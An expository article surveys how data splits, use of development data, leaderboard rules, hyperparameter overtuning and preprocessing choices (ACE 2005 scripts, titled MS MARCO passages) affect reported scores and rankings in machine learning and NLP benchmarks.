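One of their comparisons shows that "better" can be ambiguous. They trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews from 3,000 examples. XLM-RoBERTa did a little better on most single splits, but it occasionally failed to learn, which pulled its average score slightly below BERT's. BERT came first in 24% of runs that used a single split and in 56% of runs that averaged twenty splits. Someone who can train several times and keep the best model may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

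The computation required grows in proportion to the number of splits. Gorman and Bedrick trained six taggers on twenty splits of two corpora, which took 240 runs instead of the 12 needed for one split of each. They needed a computing grid to retrain Flair, the newest of the six, and wrote that many researchers may not be able to do the same.

### Scores across splits in 2025 and 2026

The split matters most for small datasets. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) reports results on five splits of a dataset for detecting defective nuts. The top-ranked method's balanced accuracy ranged from 83.8% to 88.9%, and no method won on every split. The leading methods differed by about as much as scores varied from split to split. But the methods tended to do well or badly on the same splits, so comparing them on one shared split removes much of the variation.

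Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, examined the widely used official split of E-DAIC, a collection of interviews labelled for depression. The split has 163 participants for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing, so each test participant accounts for 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. They trained 96 variants of a system and ranked them twice, by cross-validation on the 219 participants outside the test set and by score on the official test set. The cross-validation winner came 20th on the test set, and the test-set winner came 41st in cross-validation. Between the two rankings, 25.4% of all pairs of variants changed order. When they resampled the 56 test participants with replacement 4,000 times, the test-set winner finished first in only 32.3% of the samples. They note that some of the disagreement between the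 rankings may reflect real differences between the groups of participants, not just chance.

*Time to Split* (2025) compares ways of splitting data for recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose next. Developers can hold out each user's last choice, for example, or everything after a certain date. The order of the best models regularly changed with the kind of split.

Results on education data support Søgaard and colleagues' point about new data. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, ran 100 random splits on each of seven datasets. On the six where it was possible, they also tested on schools, courses or other groups that the model had not seen in training. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. For the grades of Portuguese students,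 a linear model's R² fell from 0.242 on random splits to −0.097 on an unseen school. On the largest dataset, with 32,593 records, it fell only from 0.471 to 0.410. Scores held up on three of the six datasets, though on one of those three they had at first seemed to collapse because of the way Ma and Zhang had encoded the group labels.

*Splytters* (2026), a software library with 31 ways of splitting a dataset, makes such tests easier to run. In its demonstration on artificial data, one classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. This range mostly reflects how hard the splits were designed to be, so it is not a forecast for real data.

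There is also evidence that one split can be enough. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares models for tabular data on many datasets, with up to 60 splits for each. Using only one split per dataset changed the models' average win rates by well under one percentage point, apparently because random differences between splits average out over many datasets. Rankings on any single dataset are less stable, so the benchmark keeps additional splits for those comparisons.

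### The case for a fixed split

A fixed split gives every system the same test items, so if the items happen to be hard, they are hard for everyone. The hazelnut results show how much this helps. A fixed split also permits paired tests such as McNemar's, provided that the earlier team has published its system's answer to each item. A new team has to train only its own system, and only once.

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) found that when researchers can run a learning algorithm only once, McNemar's test is the only one of those examined with an acceptable rate of false positives. For algorithms they can run ten times, Dietterich recommended five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, a precursor to Xue and colleagues' design.

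A fixed split can also be more realistic than a random one. The standard tagging split divides the newspaper by section, which keeps each article whole, whereas splitting sentences at random can put part of an article in the training data and another part in the test data.

A paired test on one split covers only part of the uncertainty. As Nadeau and Bengio pointed out, most significance tests ignore the variation that comes from the choice of training set. A significant result on the standard split shows that one trained tagger beats another on text like the test set, but not that the method would still win with different training sentences, which is usually the paper's claim. The test also doesn't correct for the many systems that other groups have already tried on the same items.

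### Comparing papers and testing rankings

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates whether the scores in two papers can be compared from whether a ranking would stay the same on a different split. A shared fixed split makes papers easier to compare but does not test the ranking. Random splits do test it, but they make papers harder to compare if each team draws its own and does not publish which items went where.

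An experiment with historical English shows how hard it can be to compare scores from different splits. Kulick, Ryant and Santorini (2021), in *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English*, shared Gorman and Bedrick's worry about relying on one split, but they defined eight splits instead of drawing them at random. They kept all files from one source text together and balanced three historical periods in each part. In one setting, a parser using word representations trained on early modern text had an average F1 of 90.53 over the eight test sets, and one using BERT averaged 89.86. The standard deviations across splits were 0.69 and 0.77, larger than the 0.67 gap between the parsers, yet the first parser scored higher on every split.

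The published t-statistic of 6.05 implies that the gap between the two parsers' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.31. If the scores vary roughly normally, the better parser would lose on a shared split about one time in sixty, but it would appear worse about one time in four if two papers each tested one of the parsers on a different split. Averaging over several private splits reduces this risk, but readers still can't run a paired test.

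| Practice | Can a reader compare two papers' scores? | Does it test whether the ranking survives? | Training runs per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed split | Yes, if the rest of the setup matches | No | 1 |
| K random splits, items unpublished | Only roughly | Yes | K |
| K splits with published items | Yes, if the rest of the setup matches | Yes | K |
| Several independent test sets | Yes, if the rest of the setup matches | For new test text, but not for new training data | 1 |

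The third practice addresses both questions but has a drawback. Kulick and colleagues' eight splits are an example of this practice, and TextEE, a toolkit for comparing event-extraction systems, also provides ready-made splits.

Releasing a split is better than releasing only the code that draws it. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) re-tests published gains from combining language models with graph data, such as networks of linked articles. For one earlier benchmark, the researchers rebuilt the splitting function and its random seeds from the released code. They thought the resulting splits were probably identical to the originals but could not prove it, because another part of the original program might have drawn random numbers first. They could not recover the split for one task and dropped that task from the comparison. Ishikawa and Duke cite a similar problem in a review of 66 depression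 studies. In 16 of them, the preprocessing and splits were not documented well enough for the reviewers to tell whether the same participants appeared in both training and test data.

A published split has to identify the same items in other people's copies of the dataset. Sentence numbers don't work if two groups divide the text into sentences differently, as users of ACE 2005 probably have. A list of document names avoids the problem, and splitting by document also prevents sentences from the same article from appearing in both the training and test data.

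## From 2020: development data used for training

Two teams can test on the same published list of documents and still use the development set differently, which can change their scores even though the split has the same name. In 2020, Taillé and colleagues measured the effect of training the final model on the training and development sets together (train+dev). Their strongest models gained about 1.5 points of relation F1 on ACE 2005, where new records had recently beaten the previous best by about two points.

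### Four uses of a development set

Most researchers use the development set to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They train with several values and keep the one with the best development score. The model never trains on the development examples, so its test score is still a valid measure. But the comparison is unfair if a team tries hundreds of settings for its own system and runs a competing system with its default settings.

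Researchers also use the development set for early stopping, where they end a run once the development score has not improved for some number of epochs. A system that finds both entities and relations may reach its best entity score in one epoch and its best relation score in another, so two teams with the same model and data can keep different versions of the model if they track different scores.

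On ACE 2005, adding the development set expands the training data from 351 documents to 431, a 23% increase. The test score is still valid for the final model, but a competing model trained on only the original 351 documents had less data to learn from.

Some papers report development scores where a reader expects test scores. Development scores tend to be too high, because researchers picked the settings and the epoch that maximised them. The development set also contains different items from the test set, which may be easier or harder. On CoNLL04, four models that Taillé and colleagues trained had relation F1 scores 1.7 to 4.9 points higher on the development set than on the test set. On ACE 2005, two of the same four scored about three points lower on the development set. A reader therefore can't convert a development score into a test score by subtracting a fixed amount.

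A development score does little harm if it is labelled as one, but it can mislead readers when someone copies the number without the label. *EDM3* (2023), a paper on detecting events in text, labels all the scores in one results table as coming from the public development split. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about business data, is more careful. Its 80 validation tasks had been used repeatedly to choose a threshold, check corrections to the scoring and compare designs. The paper therefore calls every validation score an optimistic estimate and prints it only beside the matching test score, which comes from a single run on 80 other tasks.

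Language-model benchmarks may use the word differently again: MMLU's development questions are worked examples that evaluators place in the prompt.

### What 22 papers on relation extraction did

Taillé and colleagues collected scores from 22 papers, dated 2014 to 2020, on systems that find entities and the relations between them. They read the experiment descriptions and, where they could, the source code. They often found mistakes only because the code was public. Since code was sometimes missing, they don't claim to have found every mistake.

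They marked five of the 22 papers as explicitly using train+dev: Gupta and colleagues (2016), two papers by Giannis Bekoulis and colleagues (2018), Giorgi and colleagues, and Markus Eberts and Adrian Ulges (2020). All the strict scores they list for Gupta's split of CoNLL04 come from these papers, so those scores match in this respect. None of the three scores on Miwa and Sasaki's older split has the mark. On ACE 2005, only the score from Giorgi and colleagues has it. Papers without the mark may also have trained on the development data without saying so.

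The most common mistake they found concerned the metric. Researchers score relations by three criteria, which Bekoulis and colleagues distinguished in 2018. Suppose a system has to report from "Tim Cook runs Apple" that a person works for an organisation.

- Under the strict criterion, the system must mark exactly the words "Tim Cook" and "Apple", label one a person and the other an organisation, and name the right relation.
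- Under the boundaries criterion, the words and the relation must be right but the entity types don't matter, so a system that takes Apple for a place still scores.
- Under the relaxed criterion, which Gupta and colleagues used, one correctly typed word is enough for an entity of several words.

Three papers compared their boundaries scores on ACE 2005 with earlier strict scores, which made the new systems look better than they were. A fourth, by Victor Sanh and colleagues (2019), described a strict evaluation, but its code ignored entity types and checked only the last word of each entity. The code also dropped every ACE 2005 sentence without a relation from both the training and test sets. Taillé and colleagues found both changes "almost invisible" in the paper.

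### Five runs with and without the development set

To measure how much these differences affect scores, Taillé and colleagues trained four models. Two used BERT, which its developers had pretrained on large amounts of text, and two used a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that starts with little more than ready-made word representations. In each pair, one model found entities by labelling words one at a time and the other by scoring every span (stretch of consecutive words) of up to ten words.

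The researchers trained each model five times with early stopping. Each run lasted at least 10 epochs and ended when the strict relation F1 on the development set had not improved for five epochs, or after 100 epochs at most. They then retrained on the training and development sets together for the number of epochs that early stopping had found, because they could no longer use the development set to decide when to stop once it was part of the training data.

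The table gives the average strict relation F1 on the test set, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets.

| Model | ACE 2005, training set only | ACE 2005, train+dev | CoNLL04, training set only | CoNLL04, train+dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word by word | 59.7 (1.1) | 61.2 (1.1) | 68.3 (1.9) | 70.0 (1.2) |
| BERT, spans | 59.6 (1.0) | 61.2 (1.3) | 67.8 (0.6) | 70.1 (1.2) |
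| BiLSTM, word by word | 50.3 (1.4) | 50.1 (1.4) | 60.6 (1.9) | 61.6 (1.8) |
| BiLSTM, spans | 49.4 (1.3) | 49.3 (0.2) | 56.1 (1.4) | 58.2 (1.5) |

On ACE 2005 the two BERT models gained 1.5 and 1.6 points. Single runs of the same model typically differ from their average by about one point, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.7. Each gain is a little over twice that, which is suggestive but not decisive. The evidence is stronger because both models gained, and because they also gained on CoNLL04.

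Training on train+dev did not improve the BiLSTM models on ACE 2005, though it did on CoNLL04, which has far fewer training sentences. On ACE 2005, it increased BERT's lead over the word-by-word BiLSTM from 9.4 points to 11.1. So a reader cannot correct for train+dev by subtracting a fixed amount from the scores, even on a single dataset.

Many papers report only one run or don't state the number of runs. If two teams each train the same BERT model once, one on the training set and the other on train+dev, the team using train+dev will report the higher score about five times in six, assuming run-to-run variation is roughly normal.

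The 1.5 points gained by training on train+dev are also large compared with the progress researchers were reporting. In the list that Taillé and colleagues compiled, the best strict relation score on ACE 2005 rose from 49.5 in 2014 to 55.6, 57.5, 59.6, 60.2 and then 62.8 in 2019. The increases after the first were 1.9, 2.1, 0.6 and 2.6 points. The 1.5-point gain is larger than one of these and more than half the size of each of the others.

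Giorgi and colleagues state that they chose their settings on ACE 2005 by five-fold cross-validation on all the data outside the test set, then trained on all of that data. They reported a new best average of entity and relation F1, 72.92, which is 0.42 points above the 72.50 of Xiaoya Li and colleagues (2019). The word-by-word BERT model of Taillé and colleagues, which has a similar design, gained 0.4 points on entities and 1.5 on relations when it was also trained on the development data, or about 0.95 on the same average. If Li and colleagues trained on the training set alone, the extra documents could account for the whole lead.

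Mixing up the two metrics has a larger effect. Taillé and colleagues estimate that scoring by boundaries instead of the strict criterion adds 2.5 to 3 points on ACE 2005, a relative gain of about 5%, but almost nothing on CoNLL04. They attribute the difference to the labels. In CoNLL04, each relation type occurs with only one pair of entity types, so a model that gets the relation right has nearly always got the entity types right as well. In ACE 2005, the part-whole relation alone occurs with nine different pairs.

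The two effects add up. The same word-by-word BERT model scores 59.7 under the strict criterion when trained on the training set, and 64.4 under the boundaries criterion when trained on train+dev. This 4.7-point difference is larger than any step in the record since 2016.

### For and against refitting

Retraining on all the labelled data once the settings are fixed, called refitting, is ordinary practice in machine learning, because someone building a system for use has no reason to leave out a fifth of the labels. The case for it is strongest with small corpora. CoNLL04 has only 1,153 sentences outside the test set and no agreed development set, so train+dev is the only training set that does not depend on how each researcher splits the data. Organisers of shared tasks (competitions on a common dataset) usually let participants use the training and development data as they like, and withhold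 the test data until the end.

A recent experiment shows that failing to refit can distort a comparison too. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own program, Orcetra, which tries many models on a table of data within a time limit and returns the best one. The original version had chosen the winner by its test score, and they wanted to measure how much that mistake had affected its results. They ran one set of searches on 104 datasets, scored it in three ways, and compared each set of scores with the same results from two established programs.

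| How Orcetra's model was chosen and trained | Share of datasets on which Orcetra won |
|---|---|
| Best score on the test set | 37.5% |
| Best score on a validation set | 32.7% |
| Best score on a validation set, then refitted | 40.4% |

Choosing on the test set added 4.8 percentage points, and refitting added 7.7. Refitting raised the share of each dataset used for training from 64% to 80%, a quarter more data, about the same increase as on ACE 2005. The two rival programs also trained on the full 80%, so the refitted version is the fair one to compare with them. The 7.7 points amount to eight of the 104 datasets, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

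The gain from extra data can also be modest. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Challenges in Multimedia Event Extraction* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 0.6 points for text and 1.3 for images on M2E2, a benchmark for finding events in news text and images.

Training on train+dev is objectionable mainly when a team doesn't disclose it. Scores remain comparable if every team refits or none does, but if one refits and doesn't say so, readers credit its model with the effect of the extra data. A team that wants to show a better design can avoid the problem by reporting scores with and without the development data, as Taillé and colleagues did. This adds little work, because the team has to train on the training set alone anyway to find the number of epochs.

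### What leaderboards allow

Some benchmark organisers have written rules on using development data. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), a collection of datasets for learning from networks such as links between papers, has a leaderboard for each dataset. OGB's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* allows teams to use only the training labels freely. They may use validation labels for ordinary tuning of settings, but not as model input or to search for settings by gradient-based methods.

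OGB makes one exception, for the dataset ogbl-collab. The task is to predict which researchers will work together in a given year from all their past collaborations, and the validation labels are part of that past. Teams may therefore train on these labels and use them as input, but only after they have fixed their settings. OGB acknowledges that its rules suit some methods badly, including time-series models and methods that learn from validation labels how to extrapolate to the test period. It encourages researchers to set up their own protocols for those methods.

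The Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) covers networks that change over time. Its *Rules for Leaderboard Submissions* also forbid gradient descent on the validation split. But some models for these networks have a memory module, which stores recent events, and teams may update it with the validation data and even the test data. This does not change the model's weights. The two benchmarks therefore have different rules on using validation data as model input, and a method that follows one set of rules may break the other.

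A single organiser can have more than one rule. For its large-scale challenge, OGB asked teams to develop models on the training and validation sets and to use the test data only for the final predictions. This instruction placed no separate limit on the validation data, so scores from the challenge and from an ordinary OGB leaderboard may reflect different uses of the validation labels.

Rules about tuning are hard to enforce, so organisers mostly rely on disclosure. OGB's leaderboard form asks teams to list every setting they tuned and the values they tried, with an asterisk on the values they selected by validation performance. The leaderboard doesn't show these lists, so readers can't see how thoroughly each team searched. *CFM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of wireless channels, requires teams to state with each result which benchmark data and outside data went into the model.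 It bars teams from updating a model's parameters on the validation split, and it lists results separately if the developers had access to test material.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, includes a check for training on development data that doesn't rely on anyone's honesty. Its developers published a validation split of 498 questions and kept the test split private. They drew both splits the same way, and the scores of 13 models differed between the two by an average of 0.05 points and a maximum of 0.16. If a new model scores much higher on the validation split than on the test split, the developers conclude that it was trained on the validation questions. This should catch a model that has memorised the answers, but train+dev could go unnoticed if the model learned something general from the 498 questions, because its scores would improve on both splits.

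### A separate set for choosing the epoch

Van der Goot asked what researchers lose when they use development data to pick the best epoch. Doing so inflates the development score of every version of a model. To compare versions fairly, researchers then use the test set, so the community adapts to its quirks sooner. If this happens after N evaluations, the number of papers the test set can serve is N divided by the average number of models each paper evaluates on it.

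To see whether this was happening, van der Goot randomly selected 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and counted the new models each had evaluated on test data. Half of the 2010 papers had evaluated fewer than four, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers. Many papers, especially the later ones, did not specify which split their results came from, so van der Goot had to work it out from the main results or the code.

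The remedy is a fourth part of the data, which van der Goot calls the tune split. Researchers choose the epoch on the tune split, compare versions of the model on the development set, and confirm the result on the test set. The extra split leaves less data for training, so for the final run they can add it to the training data and choose the epoch on the development set. This is a limited form of refitting that keeps some data for early stopping.

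Van der Goot tried the idea on two parsers and nine treebanks (collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked). For one parser the best settings changed on all nine treebanks, and for the other on six. The final scores differed by at most 0.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With a tune split, one parser did better on five treebanks and worse on four, which does not support the paper's conclusion that it clearly improved. The benefit of a tune split is that researchers can compare versions and study errors on a development set they have not already optimised for.

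The idea also appears outside van der Goot's work. Organisers of machine translation competitions have supplied an extra development test set since 2006, though without agreed rules for using it. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026), a study of programs that assign subject terms to German scientific literature, uses two validation sets. The researchers used one, which resembles the training data, to detect overfitting during training. They tuned their settings on the other, which has the same balance of subjects as the test set.

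Tuning can also do harm if researchers try so many settings that they end up with one that only looks good on the validation data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often this happens. They reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, which had kept the validation and test score of every setting. Their measure, relative overtuning, is

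(E_final − E_best) / (E_first − E_best).

E_first is the test error of the first setting tried, and E_final is the test error of the setting with the best validation score at the end. E_best is the lowest test error among settings that led on validation at some point. If the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the final choice has 16%, the overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2, so a fifth of the possible gain was lost. A value above 1 means the team would have done better to keep the first setting.

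About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the measure was above 1. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score, because the measure becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Results also varied widely across the seven studies. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs showed overtuning and over 15% showed severe overtuning.

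Schneider and colleagues separate this loss from the gap between validation and test scores, which they expect in any search and consider harmless as long as the validation scores rank the settings correctly. This fits van der Goot's finding that the choice of tuning data changed the settings but not the final scores, and it also fits Zhang and Zhao's accuracy figures. On two thirds of their 79 classification datasets, the model with the best validation score matched the best test score in the search. Choosing on the test set instead raised accuracy by 0.27 points on average, but by 3.25 points on one dataset.

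### Clean labels in weakly supervised learning

In weakly supervised learning, the development set can be the most valuable data a team has. To save on annotation, researchers label the training data with keyword rules, databases or other cheap sources, which make many errors, and develop methods that learn well despite those errors. But to choose settings and decide when to stop training, they have often used a validation set correctly labeled by hand.

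*Losses over Labels* (2022) proposes one such method. It notes that WRENCH, the field's standard benchmark, sets aside 10% of its data for validation, and that this is often enough to train an ordinary supervised model. The paper therefore adds a baseline trained only on the validation labels.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, made that comparison systematically for five weakly supervised methods on eight WRENCH datasets, whose validation sets ranged from 178 to about 12,000 items. Training a model directly on the clean validation set beat all five methods in almost every case. When they chose settings using validation labels from the same weak sources as the training labels instead of clean ones, or picked settings at random, the methods barely did better than the weak labels they had learned from.

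They also reduced the number of clean labels. For most classification tasks, training directly on the clean examples overtook COSINE, one of the best weakly supervised methods, with 10 to 20 examples per class. With fewer than five per class, COSINE was ahead. For finding names in text, direct training needed 50 clean sentences to overtake COSINE on one dataset and 400 on another. Those 400 equal about 0.3% of the weakly labelled sentences used to train COSINE.

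These methods used validation data for its intended purpose, choosing settings, but the comparison was unfair because it credited them with working without clean labels when they needed those labels. Zhu and colleagues recommend training on the clean labels whenever they exist. As a minimum, they propose a simple baseline that trains first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. Even with five clean examples per class, the more elaborate methods barely beat this baseline when they also trained on the clean data.

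*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) tests whether weak supervision is useful by comparing three models: one trained on the weak labels, one on the weak labels and then the validation set, and one on the validation set alone. Weak supervision counts as useful only if one of the first two does significantly better than the third. All three have access to the same clean labels, so the comparison shows what the weak labels add.

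## From 2023: the measured effect of preprocessing

Two teams can use the same list of documents and the same amount of training data and still test on different items, because each team has to turn the distributed files into sentences, words and labels. In 2020, Taillé and colleagues saw signs of this in ACE 2005, where two groups' sentence counts for the same number of documents differed by 37%. Sentence counts don't measure the effect on scores, however. Measuring that requires training the same model on two versions of a dataset that differ only in preprocessing, which several groups have done since 2023.

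### Three scripts for ACE 2005

Event extraction is the task of finding the events a text reports and the people, places and things involved in them. In the first step, event detection, a system given a sentence about Elon Musk quitting as a chief executive should mark "quitting" as the trigger, the word that signals the event, and label it as the end of a job. In the next step, argument extraction, the system marks "Elon Musk" as the person who left and "chief executive" as the position.

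*The Devil is in the Details* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collected 116 papers on the task from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2022. About 70% of them used the English part of ACE 2005. Three public preprocessing scripts for this dataset were used repeatedly, but 63% of the papers did not specify their preprocessing. Nearly all of these neither named a script nor released code, and a few released a script that no other paper used.

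The percentages appear to refer to all 116 papers, including the 30% that did not use ACE 2005 and so had no reason to name a script for it. If that 30% is counted in the 63% with unspecified preprocessing, about 47% of the papers that used the corpus did not specify their preprocessing.

| | ACE-DYGIE | ACE-OneIE | ACE-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| Software for splitting sentences and words | spaCy | NLTK | CoreNLP |
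| Form of an entity mention | main word | main word | whole phrase |
| Triggers of several words | no | yes | yes |
| Pronouns | no | yes | yes |
| Time expressions and values | no | no | yes |
| Words and punctuation marks | 305,266 | 310,020 | 300,477 |
| Triggers | 5,055 | 5,311 | 5,349 |
| Arguments | 6,040 | 8,055 | 9,683 |
| Types of argument role | 22 | 22 | 35 |

The number of triggers differs by at most 6%, but ACE-Full has 60% more arguments than ACE-DYGIE. For example, in the invented sentence "He resigned on Tuesday," the event has no arguments under ACE-DYGIE, which leaves out pronouns and time expressions. It has one under ACE-OneIE ("He") and two under ACE-Full ("He" and the time). A system that marks "He" as an argument is therefore correct under ACE-OneIE and ACE-Full but wrong under ACE-DYGIE.

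### What happens to F1 when only the script changes

Peng and colleagues retrained eight published models, first on the data each model's developers had used and then on data from the other scripts. They kept all other settings the same and averaged three runs. The table shows how many F1 points each model gained or lost when the script changed.

| Model | ACE-DYGIE, triggers | ACE-DYGIE, arguments | ACE-OneIE, triggers | ACE-OneIE, arguments | ACE-Full, triggers | ACE-Full, arguments |
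|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCNN | −4.7 | −9.2 | −4.3 | −8.0 | original | original |
| DMBERT | −6.3 | −6.7 | −5.2 | −7.6 | original | original |
| CLEVE | −5.4 | −6.2 | −3.3 | −6.3 | original | original |
| BiLSTM+CRF | −3.8 | +3.1 | −4.1 | +3.2 | original | original |
| BERT+CRF | −4.2 | +2.4 | −4.2 | +3.4 | original | original |
| EEQA | original | original | −0.5 | +0.1 | +3.6 | −4.1 |
| Text2Event | original | original | +2.5 | +3.0 | +4.7 | −1.0 |
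| PAIE | no triggers | original | no triggers | −0.7 | no triggers | −15.2 |

All seven models that find triggers have higher trigger scores with ACE-Full than with either of the other scripts, usually by three to six points. Argument scores don't change in a consistent direction. Moving from ACE-Full to ACE-DYGIE lowers DMCNN's argument score by 9.2 points but raises BiLSTM+CRF's by 3.1. Changes of less than a point are within the variation between runs, but most of the changes are much larger.

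PAIE, which only extracts arguments, loses 15.2 points on ACE-Full, probably because the mentions there are whole phrases. It has to find the first and last word of every argument itself, which is harder for a whole phrase than for its main word. DMCNN, DMBERT and CLEVE instead receive a list of candidate phrases and only have to choose a role for each.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Peng and colleagues rescored the models by a stricter rule, which discards predicted phrases that don't exactly match a candidate instead of counting them as false predictions. The rule raised PAIE's precision by 4.4 points on ACE-DYGIE and by 21.9 points on ACE-Full, where many of its errors were evidently phrases with the wrong boundaries. PAIE's F1 became 73.8 on ACE-DYGIE and 65.0 on ACE-Full. This narrowed the gap between the scripts from 15.2 points to 8.8, so a good part of the original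 gap came from how the scoring program treated inexact matches.

The preprocessing script can also change which of two models scores higher. In one comparison, PAIE used the triggers that CLEVE had found, so the two systems differed only in how they extracted arguments.

| Argument F1 | ACE-DYGIE | ACE-OneIE | ACE-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVE | 54.8 | 54.7 | 61.0 |
| PAIE, with CLEVE's triggers | 56.5 | 56.7 | 52.7 |

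PAIE leads by about two points on the first two scripts, which is not much more than the variation between runs (CLEVE's standard deviation is about 1.3 points). On ACE-Full, CLEVE leads by 8.3 points, far more than that variation. A researcher who used ACE-Full would have called CLEVE clearly better, while one who used either of the other scripts would probably have preferred PAIE.

Some older papers differ in which arguments they counted. When Peng and colleagues retrained DMCNN, a model from 2015, its argument F1 was 43.2, about ten points below the published 53.5. They traced the gap to an older convention of leaving out the arguments of every event whose trigger the system had missed. When they left those arguments out, their retrained model scored 53.9. Most newer papers that study only argument extraction instead give the model the correct triggers, which raises PAIE's F1 on ACE-Full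 from 52.7 to 65.0.

Peng and colleagues recommend that everyone use ACE-Full because it keeps the most annotations, or at least use a public script and name it. They released a toolkit, OmniEvent, with scripts for ACE 2005 and other datasets, but the corpus licence doesn't allow them to share the processed ACE 2005 files. Only 4% of the papers used ACE-Full, so a team that follows the recommendation has to retrain older models to compare its results directly with most earlier work.

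### When the same script gives different data

Naming the preprocessing script is not always enough to reproduce the data. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2024) noted in *TEXTEE* that different versions of the NLTK package may split sentences and words differently, so two teams can run the same script and get different data. Peng and colleagues list the versions they used (spaCy 2.0.18, NLTK 3.5 and CoreNLP 4.4.0), but most papers on the task don't name the script.

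Huang and colleagues also found that the scripts in use produce 22, 35 or 36 types of argument role, and that papers differ in which test items they allow. Only some papers allow triggers of several words. Some remove test texts that are too long for the model, so systems that handle long texts are tested on a harder version of the same benchmark.

The splits also cover different numbers of event types. After preprocessing with the ACE-DYGIE script, the training set contains 33, the test set 31 and the development set only 21. A team that chooses its settings on the development set therefore gets no information about at least 12 types, most of which appear in the test set.

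To remedy this, Huang and colleagues split the text once for TextEE, using the program Stanza 1.5.0, and stored the offsets, which are the positions where each word begins and ends in the original file. Anyone with a licensed copy of the corpus can get the same words and sentences by running their script, which reads the offsets instead of splitting the text again. The offsets contain no news text, so publishing them does not give the corpus to people without a licence.

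TextEE also keeps every text, allows triggers of several words and accepts overlapping arguments. For each dataset, it pools all the labeled data and makes five new splits, chosen so that the three parts of each split have similar numbers of event types, role types, events and arguments. It reports the average score across the five.

TextEE adds another version of ACE 2005, with 5,348 events and 8,097 arguments in 22 roles. This version differs from the output of each of the three scripts that Peng and colleagues compared, so TextEE scores are comparable only with other TextEE scores. To make such comparisons possible, Huang and colleagues adapted or rebuilt 14 earlier methods and tested them on up to 16 datasets.

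Much of the reported progress on event extraction did not appear in Huang and colleagues' experiment. On ACE 2005, six of the nine complete systems had a trigger F1 between 69.9 and 71.3, and DyGIE++, from 2019, had the highest. Huang and colleagues suggest that dataset choice, splits and data processing may have influenced the improvements in earlier papers, but their experiment can't separate preprocessing from the other causes. They also gave all models of one kind the same pretrained language model, which removes another advantage that newer systems may have had.

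### Added titles in MS MARCO

The ACE 2005 scripts mostly differ in what they leave out. Preprocessing can also add information that the benchmark's organisers meant to exclude, as happened with MS MARCO, a widely used collection for testing search systems. Microsoft built it from queries to its search engine, Bing. In the passage search version, a system has to find the right passage for each query among 8.8 million.

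Lassance and Clinchant (2023), in *The tale of two MS MARCO*, found that researchers were using two versions of these passages under one name. One is the official collection, and the other has the web page's title in front of many passages. They traced the titles to a 2020 paper on a system called RocketQA, which did not explain where the titles came from. The titled version then spread through Tevatron, a popular toolkit for training search models. People who tried to reproduce results with the official passages failed until they noticed the titles.

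Titles help a search system because they often resemble the question. One query in the collection is "what is project charter in project management". The right passage describes a project charter but doesn't contain the question, while its added title is "What Is a Project Charter?" For a query about the year of the Maastricht Treaty, 101 passages contain both words of the treaty's name, but only eight have the name in the title, and one of those is the labeled answer.

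Whether a passage has a title is also correlated with whether it is labeled as a right answer. Only 64.5% of the passages have a title, apparently because many passages occur on several web pages and it is unclear which page's title to use. These repeated passages are also more likely to be right answers that nobody labeled. Of the 6,980 development queries that most papers report results on, 73.4% have a right answer with a title and 28.8% have one without (a few have both). From these figures, a titled passage is about 1.4 times as likely to be a labeled answer as an untitled one.

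The organisers of the TREC Deep Learning track, a yearly evaluation that uses the same passages, had anticipated this problem. They had assembled the collection from search results for the queries, including the test queries, so knowing which passages come from which page gives a system information it would not have in real use. They forbade participants to use that information and discouraged them from adding data to the passages.

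Lassance and Clinchant trained two kinds of search model on each version, keeping the training method the same. DPR represents queries and passages as lists of numbers and compares them, while SPLADE matches weighted words. The score for the development queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR@10). A query scores 1 if the labeled answer comes first, 1/2 if second and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if it is not in the top ten. Each TREC query has many answers, which assessors graded without seeing titles. The score for these queries (nDCG@10) is higher the nearer the best passages are to the top. All figures are multiplied by 100.

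| Model | Passages | Development queries | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | official | 33.8 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| DPR | with titles | 35.3 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| SPLADE | official | 37.7 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| SPLADE | with titles | 38.5 | 70.6 | 67.1 |

With the titled version, DPR gained 1.5 points on the development queries but lost 4.0 on the TREC 2020 queries, and both changes are statistically significant. The gain is about as large as the gap between two published methods, from 32.6 to 34.0, which researchers had counted as progress. SPLADE also gained on the development queries, by a significant 0.8 points, and lost 3.5 on TREC 2020, though that loss is not significant. Whether the titled version appears to improve a model therefore depends on which queries a team reports.

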